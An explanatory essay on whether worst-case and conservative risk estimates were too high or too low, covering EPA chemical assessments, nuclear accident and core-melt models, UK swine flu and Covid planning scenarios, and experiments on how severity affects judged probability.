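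The choice of scenario can also raise an estimate, and using average inputs does not correct for this. Viscusi and Hamilton (1994), in *Superfund and Real Risks*, catalogued more than 1,430 ways people could come into contact with contaminants at 77 sites. They found that 91% of the total cancer risk came from future uses of the land, such as houses on a former industrial site or a well drilled into groundwater that nobody was drinking. EPA's guidance asked assessors to consider possible uses, even ones nobody expected. Future on-site residents appeared in eight times as many of these pathways as current on-site residents. If there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build houses on a site, the mean risk from that scenario is a tenth of the calculated figure.

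Viscusi and Hamilton concluded that EPA could achieve much of the benefit of Superfund by measures such as forbidding new housing on the sites. This would work only while the ban lasted. At Love Canal, the leaking chemical dump in New York State that helped prompt the Superfund law, local authorities built a school on the covered waste and developers built houses beside it.

Some sites look dangerous under almost any assumptions. Over half of the cancer pathways were below EPA's 1 in 10,000 ceiling even with cautious inputs, but 18 had an estimated risk above 1 in 10. A risk of 1 in 10 divided by 27 is still about 1 in 270, or 37 times the ceiling. All 14 of the riskiest pathways depended on future uses of the land, so the chance that anyone will be exposed matters more than the size of those risks.

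### Disagreements about the model

Even with average inputs, analysts must still choose which formula to use. In the perchloroethylene analysis, the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. It used mouse data, converted doses by surface area and assumed a straight dose-response line. Converting mouse doses by body weight instead lowers the estimate by a factor of about 13, so the choice of species and curve accounts for the remaining factor of about 2,700. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that tests of the same carcinogens in several species gave little reason to prefer either conversion. The analysis shows how much the estimate depends on unsettled choices, but not where in the range the true risk lies, so it can't show that EPA's figure is 35,000 times too high.

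Biologists have sometimes found that a cautious assumption was wrong. For example, certain chemicals cause kidney cancer in male rats only in the presence of a protein that is arguably unique to them. Finkel, who defended much of EPA's approach, accepted that some estimates based on male rats, perhaps including the one for unleaded petrol, might have assigned a cancer risk to a substance that posed none to humans. He also found some assessments hard to believe, such as one in which a child seemed to live mainly on fallout from a waste incinerator.

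The best-fitting curve, which critics often proposed as a replacement for EPA's upper limit, can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. Dennis Paustenbach, one of these critics, described two animal tests that were identical except for a tumour in one rat. Finkel calculated that the best-fitting curves for the two tests would give low-dose risks that differed by a factor of 174, while EPA's upper limits differed by only 25%. An estimate this unstable may be unbiased in some technical sense, but it would be of little use to a regulator.

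EPA was less cautious about lead in petrol than about benzene, which critics expected refiners to use instead. EPA's benzene studies covered working-age men, some of them Turkish shoemakers who used the chemical at home, and the agency applied the results to the whole US population. For lead, it left out any harm to children whose blood lead was below the level that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) then defined as potentially dangerous, even though many studies suggested damage at lower levels. Doctors accepted that serious effects occur at only about twice the disputed levels.

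Later evidence overtook the estimate that left more out. The CDC lowered its blood lead level of concern for children from 25 micrograms per decilitre in 1985 to 10 in 1991, and in 2012 it accepted that nobody had identified a safe level. The feared increase in benzene emissions from cutting lead was also doubtful. Leaded petrol disables catalytic converters, and some drivers were putting it in cars built for unleaded fuel. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, further analysis indicated that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions overall, because fewer converters would fail.

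### Evidence that standard assumptions can understate risk

EPA treated the straight dose-response line as the most cautious plausible choice. In 1988 John Bailar and colleagues at the Harvard School of Public Health tested this against animal data. According to Finkel, they found a significant number of cases in which a curve steeper at low doses than at high ones fit the data better. In these cases, a straight line drawn from the high doses underestimates the risk at low doses.

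Vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make PVC plastic and causes liver cancer in humans, is the best example of a high-dose test underestimating risk. An enzyme in the body converts the gas into the substance that does the damage. At high doses the enzyme is working at full capacity, so more gas adds few tumours. The original animal test exposed one group to 2,500 parts per million and another to 6,000. A line drawn from those two groups and an unexposed group gave one-ninth the potency of a line drawn from eight groups at 200 parts per million or less. EPA's usual statistical allowance raises most estimates two- or threefold, which would not have been enough to correct the error.

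This is stronger evidence than a recalculation, because researchers counted the tumours at the lower doses. But the tumours were in animals, and 200 parts per million is still an extremely high exposure. Other chemicals can depart from a straight line in the opposite direction. At the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, James Swenberg and colleagues measured DNA damage from three substances instead of counting tumours. Damage rose in a straight line with dose for one chemical, more steeply at high doses for another, and more steeply at low doses for the third.

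Field measurements can also raise some parts of an estimate and lower others. When EPA reassessed arsenic from a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, it cut its estimate of emissions from the main stacks about fourfold, but found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by a factor of about two. The two corrections tended to balance out because the leaks were close to the ground, where people breathed them. Assessors usually add the risks from separate exposures together, and the total can be too low when one exposure makes another more harmful. Among asbestos workers who smoked, the observed cancer rate was more than three times what adding the two risks would predict.

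The dispute over methylene chloride shows that a biological model can settle less than it appears to. Industry researchers had wanted EPA to cut its potency estimate 144-fold, and the agency settled on an 8.8-fold cut. Christopher Portier and Norman Kaplan, of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, reran the model with ranges of values and concluded that there was more than a 5% chance that it justified raising the estimate. EPA's old figure was an upper limit, so their result showed that the new model gave no good reason to lower that limit, not that the potency was probably higher than EPA had first thought. The most likely value could still have fallen, and neither calculation used new evidence about illness.

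Differences in susceptibility raise the average risk well above the typical person's. Finkel estimated that 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible as the typical person and 1% are about 100 times as susceptible. If laboratory rodents happen to be more sensitive than 95% of humans, the official estimate is 25 times too high for the typical person but only about four times the average risk across the population. For the most susceptible 1%, it is at least four times too low. If the rodents instead match the typical human, the estimate is about 50 times too low for 2.5% of people. Finkel based these figures on a preliminary study of lung and colorectal cancer, and a separate study of clinical data supported them.

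Finkel selected most of these examples for an article attacking the critics of conservatism, so they can't show how often the standard assumptions are too low. He made the same complaint about his opponents' examples. Agencies had little money to reassess chemicals, he argued, and relied mainly on companies and academics for new data and models. Companies tended to pursue the reanalyses likely to favour them, so a long list of estimates that agencies later reduced would be weak evidence of how many others were too high. Finkel acknowledged an opposite bias in epidemiology, where researchers may look for problems they expect to find and have difficulty publishing negative results.

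### Comparisons with human data

A more direct check compares cancer potency estimates from animal tests with estimates from human cancer cases. Allen, Crump and Shipp did this in *Correlation between Carcinogenic Potency of Chemicals in Animals and Humans* (1988) for 23 chemicals with usable data on both. They tried many ways of analysing the animal tests, and almost all gave potencies strongly correlated with the human ones, with coefficients as high as 0.9.

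This correlation is good evidence that animal tests can distinguish strong carcinogens from weak ones, which agencies need to do to set priorities. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are the right size, because a method that made every estimate 27 times too high would produce the same correlation. The human figures also come mostly from workers and others with heavy exposure, so estimating the risk at everyday doses still requires extrapolation.

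For harms other than cancer, regulators usually assume that there is a dose below which a chemical does no harm. EPA takes a dose at which test animals showed little or no effect and divides it by safety factors, typically 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the permitted daily intake, called the reference dose, is 0.05. EPA may apply further factors of up to 10 when the data are poor. This looks like a clear case of compounding conservatism, and critics have often described it that way.

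In *Beyond the RfD* (2018), Chiu and colleagues replaced the fixed safety factors behind 1,464 reference doses for 608 chemicals with probability distributions. They then estimated the dose at which 1% of people would show a given effect, along with the uncertainty in that dose. The traditional reference doses were generally within a factor of ten of the lower confidence limit on that dose. At the reference dose itself, the upper confidence limit on the share of people affected was often several percent. The standard factors were therefore roughly as cautious as deliberately using the lower limit on the 1% dose, but they did not ensure that nobody would be harmed.

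Finkel's estimate of susceptibility helps explain this result. If people's sensitivity to other toxic effects varied as widely as he thought their sensitivity to carcinogens did, about 12% of people would be more than ten times as sensitive as the typical person, and the factor of ten for human differences would not protect them. The real variation may be smaller for many effects. Chiu and colleagues worked from animal data and assumed distributions rather than surveys of sick people, and their "several percent" is an upper limit. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment (2025), a university group that wants stricter chemical regulation, has nevertheless urged EPA to stop assuming a safe threshold and to assume instead that every suspected effect has some probability at relevant exposures unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

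### What agencies did in response

EPA's Superfund office accepted part of the criticism in its 2001 guidance, *Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which allowed assessors to run simulations with a range of exposure values. The office recommended the 95th percentile of the result as a starting point for decisions, within a range from the 90th to the 99.9th. This met Burmaster and Harris's objection, because a simulation can find the percentile the agency intended. But cancer potency normally remained a single cautious number, so the method addressed the stacking of cautious assumptions in the exposure estimate but not in the whole risk estimate. In the 2004 staff paper, EPA staff still defended high-end estimates as a matter of policy.

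The White House order of May 2025 is less restrictive than the debate around it suggests. It limits reliance only on assumptions that are both "highly unlikely" and "overly precautionary", and agencies may still use these where "required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The second exception could cover nearly anything an agency wanted to defend. The order also requires staff to state how likely their assumptions are and to document how uncertainty passes through their models, as a probabilistic assessment does, so a clearly labeled 95th-percentile estimate would seem to comply.

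One of the order's main examples is a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale, which the National Marine Fisheries Service used even though it considered the projection "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the result, so courts had already begun to reject extreme assumptions before the order. The order adds an internal process at each agency for handling alleged violations, under a senior appointee, which it defines as a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the senior civil service. A political appointee may therefore decide whether a scientist's assumption was overly precautionary.

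EPA has since gone well beyond asking assessors to use averages. Its *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), which covers the six months to the end of January 2026, includes a proposal to change how the agency evaluates chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. The proposal would let EPA take workers' protective equipment into account, which would make estimates more realistic where workers actually wear it. It would also let EPA choose which uses of a chemical and which routes of exposure to consider. Leaving out an important route would lower the estimate, and Finkel's warning about removing caution while leaving the gaps in place applies directly to that change.

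In April 2026, the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told the agency's offices to review their past use of assessments from IRIS, its toxicity programme. In the memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026) wrote that when many conservative assumptions are "stacked on top of each other", the resulting "safe" level can be orders of magnitude below what occurs naturally. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that is used to sterilise medical equipment and that the human body also produces in small amounts. He noted critics' objection that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the body.

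However, the memo attributes only a small part of that gap to cautious assumptions. Fotouhi cited an EPA proposal of March 2026, which found that the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit together made the IRIS value up to five times too strict. Correcting both would still leave the "safe" level about 2,000 times below the natural one. A high natural background also doesn't prove that the IRIS value is wrong. If the IRIS level corresponds to an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, a straight-line model implies that 10,000 times as much gas adds a risk of about 1 in 100. That estimate may well be too high, which is a reasonable ground for doubting the straight-line model. But around two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so cancer statistics alone could not rule out a contribution of that size.

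Other authorities have reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, in *California releases draft cancer risk assessments for two air toxics*, put the risk from ethylene oxide at more than 800 in a million at current exposures, based on draft values and early research. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, argued that the new studies EPA cited did not measure comparable outcomes and that one of them supported the old value. The group campaigns against the current policy, but readers could check its claim against the studies. According to the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Rollback of National Emission Standards*, EPA now also argues, regardless of the size of the risk, that it lacked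 the legal authority for the 2024 limits on sterilisation plants, which would have cut their emissions by 90%.

Fotouhi's memo also moved the work of estimating toxicity from IRIS to the offices that write regulations. He argued that choosing a safety factor or a dose-response curve involves policy judgement, and that each office should make that judgement under its own statute. Critics of conservative estimates had long said that these choices involve policy judgement, but Nichols and Zeckhauser and Belzer concluded that the policy should be removed from the estimate. Salon reported that EPA had deliberately kept IRIS apart from the regulating offices to protect its science from industry influence. Under the new arrangement, the people who estimate a risk work in the same office as the people who must justify a rule about it, whether their leaders want a higher or a lower estimate.

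Courts have become more demanding about evidence. EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride banned 40 uses of the solvent and set a workplace limit for the remaining 13 that was about ten times stricter than the existing one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the rule. According to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, the judges found that EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence, and they criticised how it had concluded that existing workplace rules were inadequate. The ruling decides what EPA must prove but doesn't establish how many workers the solvent harms, a question that the dispute over the 8.8-fold cut also left open.

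EPA still finds some unreasonable risks under the new policy. The National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026) reported that a draft evaluation of the solvent trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, which EPA released in August 2026 and described as "gold-standard science", found that inhalation under 19 conditions of use contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk to workers. The evaluation found no unreasonable risk to the general population. EPA has also published the default values it uses for new chemicals and invited companies to send representative data to improve them, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA*. Publishing the defaults lets outsiders see where caution enters the estimates, although companies have more reason to correct a value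 that is too high than one that is too low.

It is hard to judge whether any of this makes the estimates more accurate, because EPA is still developing ways to measure the effects of its new practices. For the six months to January 2026, EPA reported renewing the charters of existing advisory committees, naming new peer review coordinators and working on a general training course. It reported no comparison of past risk estimates with illness observed later.

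## Nuclear and pandemic worst cases checked against later findings

Cancer assessors can count tumours in rats, but nobody can run a controlled trial of a reactor meltdown or a pandemic. Analysts of rare disasters therefore work mostly from models, and officials often plan around a deliberately bad scenario. In light of later events and better models, some of these scenarios look far too severe and others far too mild. British officials made both errors with respiratory viruses within about a decade.

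### Two estimates of the deaths from a meltdown

A team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, estimated the effects of a severe accident at each of 91 reactor sites. *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) was meant to help regulators decide how far future plants should be from towns, so it applied the same five releases of radioactive material at every site, whatever the plant's design. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had prescribed the five releases. In the worst, SST1, the core is badly damaged and every safety system fails, along with the containment building, after an hour and a half.

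Near a site with 50 people per square mile, SST1, the most severe of the hypothetical reactor accident releases, would cause 47 to 140 early deaths from acute radiation and 730 to 860 later deaths from cancer. If the containment sprays still worked and the building began to leak heavily only after three hours, there would be no early deaths and 95 to 140 cancer deaths. Sandia National Laboratories told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that only SST1 produced substantial numbers of early health effects.

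Thirty years later the agency concluded that some of its past studies had been "conservative to the point that predictions were not useful". NRC staff simulated accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, for the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012). They chose mainly scenarios with a calculated frequency of at least 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and modelled hour by hour how the fuel would melt and what would escape. The table shows the cases in which operators do not use the portable pumps and generators that the NRC required after the attacks of September 2001.

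| | SST1 release, 1982 | Scenarios without the extra equipment, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the release | after 1.5 hours | after 3.5 to 45 hours |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 45% | mostly 0.5–2%, at most 16% |
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67% | mostly 0.5–2% |
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | none |
| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | essentially none |

Evacuation also explains part of the difference. Aldrich and colleagues assigned probabilities to the weather and to the emergency response. The NRC's staff modelled the actual road networks around the two plants, with bridges down and sirens not working after an earthquake, and included people who refuse to leave. They assumed that only half of the residents with potassium iodide tablets would take them, and that most of those would do so at the wrong time. Because the release usually starts many hours after the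 accident, nearly everyone close to the plant has left by then.

The later study uses a better model, but its results are still estimates, and it covers different accidents. SST1 described what would happen if everything failed, while the NRC's 2012 study aimed to estimate realistic outcomes of the likelier accidents. In a letter about the earlier siting study, NRC (1982) officials put the chance of a large release at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and said that even a large release had only a one in ten chance of killing anyone immediately. If those odds held at Peach Bottom, the average of 92 early deaths would come from no deaths in nine cases out of ten and about 900 in the other, so the most likely number was zero in 1982 as well. The letter warned that people could easily misinterpret the computer output.

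The two studies differ much less on cancer. Critics obtained a 2010 draft of the newer one, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* pointed out that its average cancer risk within 50 miles was only a factor of three below that from the 1982 worst-case release. The NRC's final report confirms that the gap narrows with distance. Most of the calculated cancers come from small yearly doses to people who return home and live with the remaining contamination, so fast evacuation prevents few of them.

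As with chemicals, the estimates of those cancers assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose. When the NRC's staff ignored yearly doses below the normal level from natural and medical sources, the estimated cancer risk fell by a factor of 100 for smaller releases and a factor of three for larger ones. Counting cancer cases cannot show which estimate is right. The World Health Organization estimated in 2006 that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 would cause 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe, but concluded that national statistics were unlikely ever to reveal them among several hundred million other cancers.

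The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan in March 2011, when the NRC's study was nearly complete, provided a partial check on its estimates. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, which fits the newer estimate of early deaths. But three reactors melted down at one site, whereas the study had analyzed reactors one at a time and cut off releases after 48 hours. It also counted only harm from radiation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 later deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the disaster's after-effects, many of them among elderly evacuees.

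### Prescribed and realistic cooling models

In 1988, the NRC began to replace the prescribed conservative assumptions in its cooling rules with realistic ones. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water while radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps must flood the core. The plant's owner must show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and that no more than 17% of their thickness would oxidise.

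Owners originally had to make this calculation with models specified in an appendix to the rule, assuming, for example, 20% more decay heat than the standard figure. When it amended the rule, the NRC (1988) acknowledged that the old requirements were restricting some reactors unnecessarily and raising the cost of electricity. The amended rule let owners keep the old method or use realistic models with an analysis of the uncertainty in the result. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) noted that the temperature and oxidation limits would stay the same.

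Suppose the limit for a reactor is 2,200°F. The prescribed models predict a peak of 2,150°F, while a realistic model predicts 1,700°F with a 95% chance of staying below 1,900°F. The prescribed models appear to leave a margin of 50 degrees, but their inputs add an unknown amount of extra caution. The realistic model leaves 300 degrees above its 95th percentile, so officials can see how cautious they are being.

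A more realistic estimate doesn't by itself make a plant safer, because the owner can use the margin it reveals to run the reactor at higher power. The method also leaves more to argue about. The NRC's guide to the new rule listed models and data that its staff considered acceptable only in general, so each owner still had to justify using them at a particular plant. The method also leaves less hidden caution to absorb errors, as Finkel warned about cancer estimates.

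### The fires that models predicted

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 burned through the cables of several safety systems, and fire has been a large part of American reactor risk estimates ever since. The industry has long complained that these estimates are too high. Pietrangelo (2009), of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote to the NRC's chairman that the approved methods implied that more than 100 severe, spreading fires should already have occurred, which he said was inconsistent with operating experience.

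Comparing predictions with plant records is a much stronger test than comparing one model with another. If a method predicts 100 fires and plants have had ten, chance cannot explain the gap, and the predicted fire rate is about ten times too high. But this tests only the fire rate. Core damage is so rare that plant records can't show how often a severe fire would lead to it, so the estimate of that probability might be too high or too low.

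Five years later, Chapman (2014) told the NRC in a presentation that he and other senior industry figures still firmly believed the fire methods were conservative overall. He accepted that conservatism is prudent in decisions but wanted results that matched experience, partly so that plants would concentrate on the right hazards. He also wanted cheaper analyses, and a lower fire estimate can save a plant owner a good deal in repairs. Plant records do suggest that the estimates are too high, though they aren't enough to say confidently by how much. The records agree better with the methods' qualitative findings, such as which kinds of fire matter.

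### Calculated and observed core melts

The record suggests that calculated probabilities are too low for core melts as a whole. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which was higher than experts had previously thought. Manufacturers have since claimed far lower probabilities. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, the French company Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor.

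Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compared the industry's estimates with the historical record. He counted eight core-damage accidents in a little more than 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. He concluded that this record ruled out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, and that no reasonable allowance for differences in safety over time or between regions would change this.

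The strength of that conclusion depends on which accidents count. Some damaged only part of the fuel, and some happened in early or unusual reactors. The narrowest common list has three events: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately makes five. At the 1975 rate, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 core melts. The Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, gives the chance of at least as many melts as each count.

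| Accidents counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 780,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 940 |
| 3 | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 25 |

The middle row exaggerates the evidence because it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when one wave caused them all. The bottom row is the fairest to the 1975 calculation, and it still suggests that the calculated rate was too low for the world's reactors, although the evidence is no longer overwhelming. Defenders can reasonably reply that Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, not Soviet ones, and that engineers have since fixed the faults behind each accident. But an estimate that excludes Chernobyl should also exclude the years that similar reactors ran safely, and should allow for faults that no accident has yet exposed.

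Raju also argued that the debate over who should pay for nuclear accidents indicates that the industry itself has concluded its published rates are wrong. This is weaker evidence than the count, because a company that believed an accident almost impossible might still want a cap on its liability.

Calculated rates can be too low, partly because analysts often use the average share of time that a safety system is out of order, as if accidents began at random moments. A storm that cuts the power supply may also damage the backup system, making it more likely to be broken when it is needed. The estimates also vary with the analyst. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built as twins, yet the Union of Concerned Scientists found that the calculated chance of some events damaging the core was 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway. At another pair of plants with the same design, the calculated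 risks differed about 13-fold at first and about twofold after some recalculation. These differences show that the estimates are unreliable, but not whether they are too high or too low.

Fukushima's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), underestimated the tsunami hazard, and caution elsewhere, such as doubling the assumed failure rate of every pump, could not have offset that error. TEPCO first assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres and had raised the figure to about 6 by 2011. The wave that struck was about 14 metres high. It flooded the site, which stands some 10 metres above the sea, and disabled most of the emergency generators. In 2008, TEPCO staff had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible if a great earthquake struck off that part of the coast. Managers thought the scenario too uncertain to act on and asked for more study.

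### What no events can show

A record without accidents proves less than people tend to think. If a disaster has a chance p of happening in any year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the quiet record would not contradict at the 95% confidence level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

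*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. The rule puts the upper limit on a risk at about 3/n after n trials without an event. A surgeon with 300 uneventful operations can therefore claim only that the risk is probably below 1 in 100. After thirty years without a disaster, the annual chance could still be as high as about 10%. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one event and 7.8/n after three.

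Supporting Areva's figure of one core melt per 1.6 million reactor-years would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without a melt, or 12,000 years with 400 reactors of that design running. But a single early meltdown would be strong evidence against the figure, because at that rate the chance of even one in 15,000 reactor-years is about 1%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper from the University of Strathclyde, warns that multiplying several such limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends starting from what is already known about similar events and reporting the whole range of uncertainty. For reactors, those events include near misses and component failures, which are far more common than meltdowns.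 This narrows the range, but the result depends on how well the analyst judged which events were similar, a judgement the rule of three does not need. Both methods assume that next year will resemble the years on record.

### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico. Sir Liam Donaldson, England's Chief Medical Officer, warned that as many as 65,000 people in the UK could die, according to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*. That worst case was about 140 times the recorded toll of 457.

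That figure also came from pessimistic inputs. It assumed that about 30% of the population, or 18 million people, would fall ill, which meant that about 1 in 280 of them would die. Williams (2010), a news report on the official review, put the number who fell ill at 800,000, which implies that about 1 in 1,750 died. On those figures, the worst case overestimated the number of cases about 23 times and the death rate about six times. The size of each error is uncertain because many people with mild cases never saw a doctor. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* said that nobody could sensibly estimate the share of patients who would die without blood tests to show how far the infection had spread. It added that swine flu was less mild than many people now believe. The victims were young enough that the years of life lost fell between those of a normal winter and the 1968 pandemic.

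The government had already cut its worst case from the 750,000 extra deaths its planners had assumed before the outbreak, more than 11 times Donaldson's figure. Officials lowered the worst case again as data came in, to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The government had planned to buy 132 million doses of vaccine, two for each resident, but could not adjust this order as easily because its contract with the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had no break clause.

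Dame Deirdre Hine reviewed the response for the government in *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010). She put the cost at £1.2 billion, including about £655 million spent preparing for a pandemic, and called the response "proportionate and effective". She did not say what the worst-case figure should be. She recommended that a working group review how officials calculated their planning scenarios, and told ministers to consider whether they wanted to pay for coping with all 750,000 deaths.

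### The planning figure for a new disease

UK officials kept their worst case of 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, which assumed that half the population, about 30 million people, would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) shows that the same risk assessments contained a separate worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza. This was 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths in 2014 and 2019, and 101 to 1,000 deaths in 2016.

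By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to The Independent's *Government's ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* (2024). This was over 1,000 times the planning figure for a new disease. It was also more than a quarter of the 820,000 deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario, a figure that would have seemed absurd to a critic who looked only at swine flu. The Covid-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines, whose effects the planners had deliberately left out.

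Officials based the low figure solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which health authorities had contained. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had said a new outbreak was likely but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that. The Inquiry called relying on SARS alone a "significant error" and the lack of any scenario for a new pathogen on a pandemic scale a "fundamental error". It also rejected several government witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

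Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies secretariat, testified that it did not have the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. Each added scenario does take money and staff, but she was describing a choice between one large scenario and several, and the government had relied on influenza to stand for all pandemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single worst cases to a wider range of scenarios. It also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, which is sound advice where likelihoods are guesses, but a planner with a limited budget still needs some way to choose between scenarios.

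The high influenza figure didn't lead planners to think much about prevention either, and they prepared for the consequences of mass illness instead. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the national risk register assumed large numbers would fall ill and mentioned no action to prevent this. The epidemiologist John Edmunds blamed the scenario itself, because it described a largely unchecked epidemic.

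### Testing a worst case

In the 2016 risk assessment, officials reached 750,000 by combining high rates of illness and death. Passages released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that they conceded this "can be misleading" and that the two high rates were unlikely to occur together, but they used the total anyway. They also wrote that there was no known link between how easily a virus spreads and how severe it is, and that much worse pandemics were therefore possible. Both statements can be true, because an unlikely combination is still possible. But the officials never gave the combination a probability, so nobody can say whether it was too cautious.

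A worst case that is correctly given a low probability will usually not happen. Suppose that in 2009 one analyst had put the chance of 65,000 or more deaths at 5%, and another had put it at 0.5%. They would have given a milder outcome chances of 95% and 99.5%, so the actual toll of 457 deaths favours the second analyst by a factor of only 1.05. A toll of 65,000 would have favoured the first by a factor of ten. Countermeasures make the forecasts even harder to judge, since a vaccine that works makes the warning look exaggerated.

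One mild outcome is therefore almost no evidence that a worst case was overstated, but a long series of them is. Suppose an agency issues 59 independent worst cases, each with a stated 5% chance of coming true, and none does. The agency has probably been too pessimistic, because if the stated chances were right, the probability of this happening would be just under 5%. This is the rule of three again, applied to forecasts instead of years. Critics can also test the inputs before the outcome is known, as Pietrangelo did with fires and as they could have done with blood tests for swine flu.

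A single event that far exceeds an upper limit is much stronger evidence that the limit was too low. If 200 deaths had been the true 95th percentile for a new disease, one outbreak in 20 would have exceeded it, but very few would have exceeded it a thousandfold.

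## Whether people judge feared events more likely: experiments and forecast records

People chose the inputs behind the estimates that overstated reactor fires and understated the coronavirus. Critics of high risk estimates suspect that dread affects such choices, and that people judge an event more likely simply because it would be terrible. Psychologists have tested this idea by holding a probability fixed and changing only how bad the outcome is. The effect they find is small and depends on the circumstances, and other experiments have found that people tend to judge the outcomes they want more likely.

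### Poisonous and sour apples

The leading explanation for such an effect is asymmetric loss, which the psychologist Elke Weber reviewed in 1994. Someone unsure of the chance of catching meningitis from a colleague has a reason to estimate high, because an overestimate causes a little worry while an underestimate could lead them to ignore the early symptoms. With a cold, the two errors are about equally bad, so there is no such reason to estimate high.

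Weber and Denis Hilton had earlier studied how people turn a doctor's words into numbers. People gave vague phrases higher numbers when the illness was severe, but they did so reliably in only four of the medical stories. One of the four was about a flu jab with "a chance" of life-threatening side effects, where the patient still had a decision to make. Words are an awkward test because people know that severe illnesses are rarer than mild ones.

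Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, let people see the probability they were estimating. They showed all their internet volunteers the same three grids of 2,236 coloured cells, each cell standing for a tree in an orchard. Yellow trees made up less than 5% of one grid, half of another and more than 90% of the third. Some volunteers read that the yellow trees bore apples tainted with a lethal pesticide, and the rest read that those apples were sour. The volunteers then estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter who picked an apple at random would pick a bad one.

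| Comparison | People analysed | Average rise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous against sour apples | 73 | about 5 percentage points |
| The same experiment repeated | 100 | about 3 points |
| The same with new colours and proportions | 227 | about 3 points |
| Poisonous apples only: farmer can still act, against farmer cannot | 192 | about 3 points |

The rises are derived from the reported test statistics. All four are statistically significant at the 5% level, but severity explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in people's answers in the first three comparisons.

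The experiment in the last row tests asymmetric loss directly. All participants read about lethal apples. One group learned that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt the girl, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The other group learned that he had no feasible steps left. The first group gave higher estimates, as the theory predicts, since an error has consequences only if somebody acts on the estimate. Fear alone can't explain the gap, because the outcome was equally dreadful for both groups.

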